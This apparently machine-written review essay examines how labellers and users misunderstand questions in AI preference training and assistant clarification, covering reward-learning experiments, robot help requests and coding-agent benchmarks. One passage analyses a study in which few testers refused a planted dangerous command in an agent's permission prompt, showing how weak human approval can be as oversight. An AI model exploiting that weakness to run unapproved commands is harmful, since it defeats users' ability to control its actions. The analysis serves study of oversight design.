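But a model did no better on test labels from its own design than on labels from the other designs. One would expect it to do better if it had learned a distinct version of the question. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because balanced accuracy changes little if a model only applies a label somewhat more freely. For hate speech, the models also agreed with each other more than the labels had. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, majority labels from different designs scored between 0.48 and 0.60, and the models' predictions scored between 0.75 and 0.84. Much of the disagreement between the labels was probably random error that training averaged out.

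No layout was clearly the best, since there was no agreed right answer to compare the labels with. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts in the same project so that the quirks of one don't affect every label. A developer who tests a model only on labels from one layout may mistake an effect of the layout for a strength or weakness of the model.

### Scores and choices

Developers also have to decide whether to ask people to score each reply or choose between two. Training on choices is standard, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but some datasets turn scores into choices by pairing the highest-scored reply to a prompt with a random lower-scored one. This assumes that a person who scores one reply above another would also choose it if asked to pick between the two.

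Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's scores can contradict their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose one option but put a higher number on the one they had rejected. With chatbot replies, this may happen because someone scoring a single reply has to imagine what a good one would look like, while someone comparing two replies notices where they differ. A confident mistake might go unnoticed in a reply scored alone but stand out next to a reply that contradicts it. The two tasks may then lead people to consider different questions, even if both are meant to show which reply is better.

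*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) measures this mismatch by turning the scores for two replies into a verdict ("response 1", "response 2" or "equal") and checking whether it matches the verdict people give when they compare the replies directly. The measure counts any mismatch as inconsistency, but some mismatches are harmless. A person who gives both replies 4 out of 5 and then chooses the first may have a slight preference that the scale was too coarse to record. If she gives the first reply 5 and the second 3, then chooses the second, her answers conflict, and a reward model trained on her scores would learn the opposite of her choice.

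### What "helpful" and "harmless" leave open

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is exhausted and can't sleep. One reply suggests seeing a doctor, and another gives practical advice. A labeller picking the better reply must decide whether caution matters more than immediate help. Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the freedom to make this judgment "alignment discretion". They measured it in two public datasets of human preferences, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, by comparing labellers' choices with a list of explicit principles.

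*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarises three cases from Buyl and colleagues' analysis: the relevant principles all favour the same reply, they conflict, or none of them settles the matter. A large share of the data falls into the last two cases, where the labeller has to decide what counts. Labellers also sometimes chose the reply that every relevant principle opposed. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* suggests that the labellers misread or ignored the principles.

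Both descriptions may be too harsh. Someone has to decide which reply each principle favours before calling a choice arbitrary, and a labeller could reasonably disagree with that decision. She may also have cared about something not on the list of principles. The finding is better evidence that the instruction "choose the better reply" leaves a lot undecided than that labellers are careless.

Whether this freedom leads to drift depends on what the developer wanted to know. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries were told to give their own opinion instead of applying an outside standard. If one person values brevity and another values detail, both have answered the intended question. But if a developer has ranked safety above helpfulness and a labeller does the reverse, she has answered a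 different question. Community Alignment participants could ask for clarification during training, but the survey experiments suggest that many people who misunderstand a task won't think to ask.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that training from human feedback is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a chatbot may say. In their view, current practice falls short of survey standards, including those on whether the questions measure the intended concept and whom the raters are meant to represent. They also point out that companies tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge disagreements.

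Such instructions can reduce drift, much as definitions helped survey respondents, but they also change what the labels are evidence of. A rater who follows a company's definition of "harmless" reports how well a reply fits that definition, so her answer should not be treated as her own preference. D'Alonzo and colleagues base their account on a close reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it covers what the company has disclosed better than what it checks internally.

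### Does the noise average out?

Developers can object that individual lapses matter little because they cancel out across many labels. For some of the data, this is true. More than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points between the two app requests, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points. The agreement between Kern and colleagues' hate-speech models also supports the objection.

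Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistent labels err in one direction, so collecting more of them does not cancel the errors. Their main evidence is that less consistent raters are more permissive, a finding that depends on the questionable ratio. The reactor requests and the tweet experiment are better evidence, because extra raters would probably not have closed the 15-point gap between the two reactor requests, or raised the share of tweets labeled hate speech in the single-screen design to that in the other designs.

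A difference in one direction is not necessarily an error, though, because nobody knows whether 79.6 or 64.7 is closer to what raters would say if they understood exactly what each reactor request involved. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model. If developers used the ratio to decide whom to remove, they would tend to remove the lenient raters, and the model would probably learn a stricter standard whether or not people wanted one.

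## Reward-learning experiments in which the true reward is known

Some researchers know the right answers because they tell people what to prefer. They teach people the scoring rule of a simple game, show them pairs of short clips of play, and ask which clip is better. A learning program then tries to infer the rule from only the clips and the choices. To measure the program's error, the researchers have a simulated player do as well as it can under the inferred rule, then count how many points it falls short under the real one.

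Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a delivery game with a known true reward. A van moves one square at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. An ordinary move takes away 1 point and a move onto brick takes away 2, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock takes away 1. The researchers described the points as dollars and had people drive the van on practice maps before comparing clips. They excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

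### Two ways to judge a clip

The obvious way to score a clip is to add up the points the van earns in it. Researchers call this total the partial return, because it covers only part of a game. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips assumes that people compare partial returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(partial return of B − partial return of A))

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how well the van is being driven. Let V be the most points a perfect player could still earn from a given position. In a game without chance, the regret of a clip is the number of points that its moves have thrown away:

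regret = V(start) − (points in the clip + V(end))

Perfect play has a regret of zero. People should prefer the clip with less regret, so the prediction becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B))

Suppose each move costs 1 point, each coin gives 1, and reaching the goal, 10 moves from the start, gives 50. In clip A, the van collects two coins in three moves but ends up 13 moves from the goal. In clip B, it collects nothing and ends up 7 moves away. Each coin disappears once the van collects it, and no others lie on the way to the goal, so V(start) is 50 − 10 = 40.

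| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Points still available at the end | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Regret | 40 − (−1 + 37) = 4 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |
| Chance that people prefer it, by partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Chance that people prefer it, by regret | 2% | 98% |

Suppose that people choose B 98% of the time, as the regret formula predicts, but the learner assumes partial return. Both clips contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so the learner can explain the choices only by the two coins. If a coin is worth c points, 1 / (1 + exp(2c)) must equal 0.98, so the learner concludes that each coin is worth −2 points. Given two equally short routes to the goal, it would send the van down the one without coins, and more choices between these clips would only strengthen this conclusion.

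The people in this example know the rule and choose sensibly. The learner goes wrong because it treats their answers as reports of which clip earned more points, when the people were judging which van was doing better.

### Which formula fits people's choices

In the delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The regret formula gave the recorded answer a geometric mean probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing (converted from the paper's logarithmic measure). Neither formula predicts single choices well. Knox and colleagues had designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but not the best route, which makes it hard for anyone to follow the regret formula exactly.

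A second test supports the idea that people look beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed, with a correlation of at least 0.3. But the researchers inferred this from people's choices and did not ask them how they understood the question. Someone might read it as "Which van makes more money?" and count the money still to come.

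The wrong formula did less lasting harm than the coin example suggests. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the learner that assumed regret reached near-perfect play more often than the one that assumed partial return. With about 180 choices or more, both always reached it, though the regret learner usually did slightly better.

However, the researchers had added a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return learner's performance, and without that batch the learner did worse than a van that moved at random. It needed the extra comparisons because partial return can't distinguish some very different reward rules. Suppose every move earned 1 point instead of losing 1. Any three-move clip would then be worth 6 points more, so comparisons between three-move clips would come out as before, but the best strategy would now be to drive around forever. To rule this out, the learner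 needs comparisons in which one clip ends early because the van has arrived or crashed. Regret does not have this problem, because a change in the best strategy changes the regret of each clip.

### Getting people to answer the assumed question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer to suit the formula, whereas Knox and colleagues had changed the formula to suit people. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one formula. They used three methods: showing each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, training people to work it out, and rewording the question.

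One experiment used a version of the game with chance in it, which calls for a third formula. If the van enters a tunnel, it comes out of a randomly chosen one. Entering is wise when the goal is far away and foolish when it is close, but a foolish van may be lucky. The change in expected return gives credit for luck:

change in expected return = points in the clip + V(end) − V(start)

V is now the average score under perfect play. Luck doesn't affect regret, which is V before a move minus the average score from making that move and then playing perfectly. In a game without chance, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed.

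The table shows how often people's answers matched the formula that the researchers were aiming for.

| Method | People per group | Target formula | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
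| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, game with chance | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The control groups in the last four experiments answered the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" In the three experiments that involved no chance, their answers matched regret about 70% of the time and partial return 54% to 60% of the time. This was so even though the instructions had shown the van's running score and explained how to calculate it, which might have pushed people towards partial return.

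### What the wording did

The researchers tried to steer people towards partial return by asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This raised agreement by about 10 points, a statistically significant effect. They tried to steer people towards regret by asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which made almost no difference. People may already have been judging the decisions when asked which path they preferred.

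In the game with chance, the question about decision-making again failed to bring people's answers closer to the regret formula. To bring answers closer to the change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both the points in the clip and where the van ended up. This hardly changed how well the answers fitted that formula, but they fitted the regret formula significantly better than the control group's did. Perhaps "start with" made people imagine choosing the opening moves themselves, which would draw their attention to the decision instead of the luck that followed.

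The researchers had voted among themselves to choose the wordings for the game without chance. One rejected wording asked which path would be better if the task ended there. This states the partial-return question more precisely than "immediate outcomes", which could include being one square from the goal. Cognitive interviews with a few players might have shown which wordings people understood as intended.

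Both rewordings seemed to help the learner in the game without chance, where programs trained on the resulting answers found near-perfect play more often than programs trained on the control group's answers. The improvement is puzzling for the question about decision-making, because those answers fitted the regret formula no better than before. The researchers judged the learning results from graphs, without a statistical test, so the improvement may be partly luck.

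### What training and displays did

In training, people learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", practised on 18 pairs of clips with feedback on 12 of them, and were told which habits to avoid. In the real comparisons, the question also named the quantity they had learned to calculate. The experiment therefore tests training and an explicit question together, so it can't show how much either would achieve alone.

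About a quarter of the answers from trained people still did not match the target. Some people may have miscalculated, and some pairs may have been ties, since two vans can easily earn the same number of points in three moves.

People trained on partial return gave answers much closer to what the learner assumed, yet the learner did poorly with them. The researchers suspected that the van was driving forever instead of reaching the goal, because most of the clips came from random moves and few ended at the goal. The learner improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the goal early. Even when people answer exactly the question a learner assumes, their answers may not contain the information it needs.

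People trained on regret also agreed with their rule more than people trained on partial return did, rating their agreement at 6.3 compared with 4.2 on a scale where 7 means "always agreed".

In practice, a developer would have to train people on one task and then ask for their judgments on another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by moving people from the delivery game to a spaceship game with a different scoring rule. The training carried over for people taught to judge by partial return, but not for those taught to judge by regret. The regret group found it harder to concentrate and were less confident in their calculations, so the researchers attribute the failure to fatigue. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, which the control groups seem to do already.

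Displaying the quantities raised agreement by 20 to 27 points, although nobody told people to use them. This method can't be used in practice, because a developer who could calculate the true scores would not need to ask people. Some of the improvement may also have come from easier questions. One clip ended early at the destination or a sheep in about 21% of the control group's pairs, compared with 46% for the group that saw partial return and 41% for the group that saw regret. Such pairs are usually easy to judge under either formula.

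In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's total reward displayed as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring robot looked clumsy. Five people provide only weak evidence, but people can find more to dislike in a robot's movements than in a van's route on a grid.

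### How much nine people can show

Each group in the rewording experiment gave about 430 answers but had only nine people, who answered about 50 questions each. A person who understands the question in an unusual way will probably do so throughout. If two of the nine people had answered strictly by points and the other seven had ignored the new wording, agreement would have risen from 54.8% to about 65%, almost exactly the observed result. The researchers' statistical tests treat the answers as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty that the wording would affect other people. The effect of training on partial return is harder to dismiss, because about five of the ten people would have had to switch completely to produce it.

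The researchers excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the rewording experiment they dropped 33 of 60, and they stopped at nine per group because they couldn't find a tenth suitable person for one group before the pool of volunteers might have changed. In the training experiment they dropped 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. Perhaps the regret training taught people the game better, but whatever the reason, the remaining groups may differ in more than their training, which weakens the random assignment.

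These exclusions make sense for a study that depends on people knowing the rule, but they limit the results to people who passed a test on what they were supposed to want. A developer can't give such a test to labellers whose wishes are unknown.

### People who know they are training an AI

People's beliefs about how their answers will be used can matter as much as the wording. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports a test of this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. All 213 participants responded to offers of $1 to $6, but 110 of them had been told that an AI would learn from their choices.

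The people training an AI refused more of the offers of $3 or less, by about a third of a standard deviation, with no detectable difference for offers of $4 or more. They expected to face the AI later for higher stakes, so they may have refused low offers to get better ones for themselves later. In a second experiment, some people trained an AI that only others would meet, and they also refused more unfair offers.

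Treiman and colleagues conclude that people give up money to teach AI to be fair. The first experiment allows another explanation, because only the AI-training group saw a picture of a webcam on each round. The picture was meant to remind them that an AI was learning, but it may also have made them feel watched, and people who feel watched may try harder to look principled.

This experiment has no true reward, since nobody told participants how much to value fairness. The control group shows only that people answer differently in the two situations. The training group's choices would mislead a developer who wants to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life, but they may be better evidence of how people think an AI should behave. A person who refuses $3 in order to teach a lesson resembles the walkers in Milli and Dragan's study who chose their route to show a robot the rules. A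 learner that takes her refusal literally will overestimate how much she dislikes a $3 offer.

The change can outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI still played differently when they returned, even after learning that no AI would use their answers. Developers therefore can't assume that labellers will go back to their usual behaviour when told to forget about the AI.

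### From vans to language models

In the most common form of chatbot training, labellers compare complete replies to the same prompt. If each reply ends the task, the partial return and regret formulas make identical predictions. V(start) cancels out because both replies start from the same prompt, and V(end) is zero for both because no reward can follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for longer tasks.

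Many replies do not end the task, though. A chatbot that asks a sensible question about the user's problem hasn't solved it yet, but may be closer to a solution than one that has given a confident guess. Similarly, halfway through a programming job, one AI agent may have patched more of the failing tests while another has passed fewer but found their common cause. A labeller who prefers the second agent is judging how the work is likely to turn out, and a learner that counts only the results so far would learn the wrong value for patches.

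*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished chains of reasoning by imagining how they will continue, so a formula based only on rewards so far misses part of what the labels express. The delivery game supports the general idea, but in that game anyone can see how far the van is from its destination. Labellers may disagree about which of two half-finished proofs is closer to success. The regret formula assumes that they can recognise the best next step, which becomes less plausible as the work gets harder.

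### Changing the person or changing the human model

A developer who finds that people are not answering the question the learner assumes can change that assumption or try to change the answers. For example, the developer of the file assistant could build the 30% misreading rate into the assistant's model of humans or add "permanently" to the question.

The case for changing the formula is strong in the delivery game, because people lean towards regret without any training and answers based on regret carry more information. Knox and colleagues tested the second point on 100 randomly generated maps, using artificial answers that followed each formula. The regret learner found near-perfect play more often with every amount of data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also avoids using partial return on short clips to simulate human answers, on the ground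 that the resulting labels don't match human judgements.

The drawback of the regret formula is that it takes a lot of calculation, because a learner has to estimate the best possible play under every scoring rule it considers. Knox and colleagues needed an approximation even for a small grid. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people take some account of what will happen after a clip but don't need the full knowledge of the game that regret requires.

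Changing how people answer lets a developer keep a simpler formula, and it may reduce differences between people that no single formula would capture. Rewording the question is easy to try, but there is little evidence that it works, and sessions that included training in a formula took about twice as long. Steering people towards partial return also replaced a way of judging they found natural with one they agreed with less, and the learner benefited only with extra comparisons. It makes more sense to train people towards a formula that already suits them and gives the learner the information it needs.

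Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. That is reasonable when the preferences are a list of points that everyone has just learned, but someone judging medical advice has no such list. If a course teaches her to look only at a reply's immediate effects, she may report something other than what she cares about, or she may come to care less about later effects, and her labels would look the same in both cases.

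The researchers also suggest collecting answers to different questions separately. Judgements of outcomes can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judgements of decisions can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner would get more information from both sets than from either alone. This depends on people treating the questions as separate. In the delivery game they did so only partly, since the group asked about "immediate outcomes" still gave some weight to where the van would go next.

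## User studies of robots and AI assistants that ask for help

When a robot asks someone to hand it a table leg, the leg they pick up shows how they understood the request. In studies of robots that ask for help, researchers know which action the robot needed and can see which one the person took. Survey researchers usually have to use answers or follow-up interviews to infer how someone understood a question.

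### Choosing a request by modelling the listener

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) worked with small robots that assemble IKEA tables. The robots ran into a problem about every two minutes and then asked for help from a person who was busy with another job and might not have seen what happened.

The software compares the tracked position of every part with what the plan requires. If a robot should be holding a particular leg and isn't, the software works out what a person could do to fix this, such as handing it to the robot. It then generates candidate requests from a small grammar of verbs, parts and prepositions, scores each one, and has the robot say the one that scores best.

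The scores come from a model that estimates how well a sentence matches an action. The researchers trained it on 326 requests that people had written for videos of furniture assembly. The simplest score is the match between the request and the needed action, but this favours short requests, because every added phrase is one more thing that might not match. "The white leg" describes the right leg well, but it describes any other white leg just as well. The better score is the chance that a listener will choose the right action:

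P(right action | request) = match with the right action / total match with all possible actions

The researchers call this inverse semantics, because it takes a model built for understanding requests and uses it to write them. For example, suppose a robot needs the white leg on the black table, and another white leg is lying on the floor. With invented numbers for the matches, the scores might be:

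| Request | Match with leg on table | Match with leg on floor | Chance of getting the right leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 / 1.80 = 50% |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 / 0.90 = 90% |

The short request matches the right leg better, but the long one is much more likely to get it.

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* tested its method by showing online workers a picture of a scene with a request, then having them choose which of five videos showed the action the robot was asking for. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the results.

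| How the request was chosen | Example | Right video |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
| Best match with the action | "Give me the white leg." | 52.3% |
| Listener model | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | A request to pick up the leg lying on the table and put it in the robot's hand | 94% |

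The template was a weak baseline because nobody could tell which part was number 2. Comparing the two scoring methods is fairer, because they differ only in whether they account for what else the listener might do. Accounting for this added 12 percentage points.

The researchers' own requests did far better still, so most of the remaining errors came from the wording rather than from unclear pictures or careless workers. Many people confused the leg "near" the table with the leg "under" it, and the grammar had no "next to". A listener model will also rate an ambiguous request as clear if it treats "near" as excluding "under" and people don't. The researchers had refined their own requests by testing them on online workers, which probably explains much of their success.

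In a second study, 16 people each spent 15 minutes with the real robots. Half heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard requests chosen with the listener model. The first group made no mistakes in 57.1% of interventions, compared with 77.6% for the second. The shares that succeeded within a minute were closer, at 70.3% and 80%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who misunderstood could try something else until the robot thanked them. The file owner couldn't do this because the assistant acted on her first answer.

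A listener model would have helped the file assistant only if it included moving the files to the recycle bin as a possible reading. "Shall I clear these out?" would then match that reading and permanent deletion about equally well, and a question with the word "permanently" would score higher.

### What a question suggests about the robot

A person who doesn't know what a robot can perceive may not know what to tell it. Goodwin (2012), in *Ask The Right Question*, summarises two experiments by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey in which robots interrupted people working under time pressure. People answered more carefully when a robot expressed uncertainty, although they didn't seem aware of its uncertainty. The robots also had to put their questions in context to get correct answers.

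The experimenters, who secretly controlled the robots, tested four kinds of information a question could include: the robot's surroundings, its own guess, how uncertain the guess was, and what its sensors were detecting. A toy robot asked about the shapes of blocks, and a full-sized one asked about its location. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments. It also did better than the combination a group of specialists had predicted would be best, which is a good reason to test questions on people rather than rely on expert judgement.

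Including a guess in the question, as in "I think this is a cylinder. Am I right?", makes it clear what kind of answer the robot needs, but it also encourages people to agree without looking. If the guess is usually right, agreement will raise the measured accuracy whether or not people understood the question, so answers to wrong guesses are a better test of understanding.

According to *Phrasing Questions* (2009), a robot's question should make clear the beliefs and intentions behind it. A question can also suggest an intention that the robot doesn't have. In *Robot*, Jackson and Williams (2018) point out that dialogue software typically asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any other part of the system has checked whether the robot should obey. They had 60 people read about a robot with two important computers in front of it. Some imagined telling it "Destroy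 the computer" and getting the reply "Should I destroy the one on the left or the one on the right?" The others imagined the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy".

Before and after reading, everyone rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to destroy a computer and whether the robot would think so. Both ratings rose more among people who had read the exchange about destroying a computer. The evidence for both differences was strong in the researchers' Bayesian analysis. For beliefs about the robot, the data were about 9,400 times as likely if the groups differed as if they didn't. For people's own moral judgement, the ratio was about 107.

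Grice's maxims predict the first result, because asking which computer to destroy is relevant only if the robot is prepared to destroy one. But the two groups also imagined giving different orders. Someone who imagines ordering a robot to destroy a computer may assume that she had a good reason, whatever the robot replies. A third group could have imagined the same order followed by "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?", a reply that Jackson and Williams planned to study next. If the file assistant asked "The videos or the photos?", the user could similarly infer that deleting either would be safe.

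Wrong assumptions about a robot can also affect the answers people give it. *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a robot that asked people a simple question to work out which object they wanted. People wrongly thought it could understand phrases such as "on the left" and "closest to me". In *I Can't Help Myself!*, by Liang, Ricci and colleagues, a robot asked passers-by in university buildings for directions, and 111 people gave them. The researchers classed a gesture as "crucial" if the words were ambiguous without it. Someone who points and says "over there" has answered the question, but a robot that processes only speech gets almost no information from the answer.

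### Do assistants ask about the right things?

AI assistants based on language models can ask about almost anything, so they have to choose what to ask. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, but that comparison doesn't show whether its questions are useful.

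*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without asking. In the file example, suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Half of users want permanent deletion, so an assistant that never asks is right 50% of the time. If everyone understood the question, an assistant that asks would be right 95% of the time, and asking would be worth 0.45. If 30% of users misread the question, the assistant is right 81.5% of the time, and asking is worth 0.315. The value falls by 30%, the same as the drift rate, because the misreaders' answers are unrelated to what they want.

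M R and colleagues used this idea to train an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator. They hid some of the details in full descriptions and turned the rest into short requests. The assistant questioned a simulated user and earned a reward for the share of hidden details it recovered. In 456 sessions, 76 people tried to match reference images using either the trained assistant or an untrained version. The trained assistant helped them get significantly closer matches with significantly fewer questions.

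This is some of the best evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. But the participants had a picture to match, so most questions about it had a definite answer. Someone who just wants an image of a family having breakfast may have no opinion about the table until the assistant asks.

Success is easier to measure in programming tasks, because automatic tests can check the result. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports and let different models ask questions before a coding agent tried to fix the bug. Another model played the user and answered from the full report.

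| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| A small model trained to ask | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The small model's questions recovered 75% of what the agent had lost through the missing information. Its lead over GPT-5 was only three bugs out of 250, so its main advantage is that it asked fewer questions. For either model, only about 37% of the questions asked for information that was in the full report but missing from the shortened one. Good questions tended to request something a user could copy and paste, such as an error message, while bad ones asked about the program's inner workings. When the researchers trained a version of the small model without rewarding it for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs,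 hardly more than with no questions.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, found less benefit from asking. They tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks such as ordering food or comparing products online. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rephrased the tasks, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding their own. On average, the agents met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the rephrased ones. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its score on the rephrased tasks (43.4% without the requirement, 42.1% with it).

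Better questions could have prevented only some of these failures. In 59.9% of the runs that scored lower than with the original instructions, the agent acted on the user's request but got it wrong. In just 17.1%, it lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the user had asked to see a draft or approve the last step, and the agent rightly stopped, but the automatic check counted this as a failure because it tested whether the agent had finished the original task.

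Missing information was therefore a smaller part of the problem than in the bug reports, from which the researchers had deliberately removed useful facts. *SWE-Clar* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure by giving coding agents one score for establishing a client's requirements and another for whether the finished software passes its tests.

An unnecessary question can even do harm. On tasks that involved taking action, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 58.3% to 47.2% when it had to ask a question despite already having the original instructions. The simulated user answered with requirements that were not in those instructions. Real people might do the same, and the assistant would then be serving a preference that its question had created. The German students, for example, readily gave opinions on an "educational contribution" that did not exist.

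### How being asked affects the user

Answering questions can make people less careful about what the assistant does next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three strict requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one correct recommendation and two that each broke a requirement.

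The participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the effect.

Users were especially likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether a user wants to install a lock herself or have someone do it, then make a recommendation that fits her choice but misses her installation deadline. She may take the question as a sign that the assistant has dealt with installation as a whole, when it asked about only one part.

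The experiment can't show that the questions alone made people check less, because the answers also shaped the recommendations. People may have checked less because the recommendations suited them better. To test this, the experiment could have included another group that answered the questions but received recommendations that weren't based on their answers.

Noticing a broken requirement was hard in any case. In a pilot study, only 6 of 21 people spotted one, even though they could have found it by comparing the recommendation with the instructions. In the main study, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI.

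### What an approval rate shows

Programming agents often ask permission before they run a command. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it submits, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review.

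A 97% approval rate might look like proof that people aren't reading the requests, but it is also what one would expect if nearly all the commands were harmless. Let h be the share of commands that a user would refuse if she understood them. Then:

approval rate = (1 − h) × approval of acceptable commands + h × approval of unacceptable commands

If 1% of commands are unacceptable, a user who catches all of them and one who catches none differ by only one percentage point in their overall approval rate, so the rate reveals little about how careful a user is. It also leaves out people who have turned the requests off. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions.

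The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people understand plans better, either. A plan describes the whole task, and a user may reject it because she wants something changed, not because she has noticed a danger.

A developer can learn more by including commands that people should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

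This shows that approval was a poor safeguard in the study, but it doesn't explain why. Some testers may have clicked without reading, which would fit the decline over a session. Others may have read the command without realising what it would do. If they thought they were approving something harmless, that would be semantic drift. Others may have understood the command and not cared, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Clearer wording would help only the testers who read the request and misunderstood it. To estimate how many there were, the researchers could have shown some testers the command alone and others the same command with a plain statement of its consequences. If the second group refused more often, that would suggest the command alone was hard to understand.

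### Can language models stand in for human readers?

Testing every question on people takes time and money, so a developer might instead ask a language model how it understands a draft question. Several of the studies above already use language models in place of users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models varied less than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong. They also differed from people in how they asked for clarification. A test with simulated users could therefore miss unusual readings of a question and moments when a confused person would complain.

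Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. They also compared the simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

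These studies test whole conversations. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how models respond to a question's design. Seven language models labelled the 3,000 tweets that people had labelled in the earlier experiment on screen layouts, three times under each of 12 designs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical model scored 0.91 against its own repeated labels, 0.76 against its labels under another design, and 0.54 against the majority of the human labellers.

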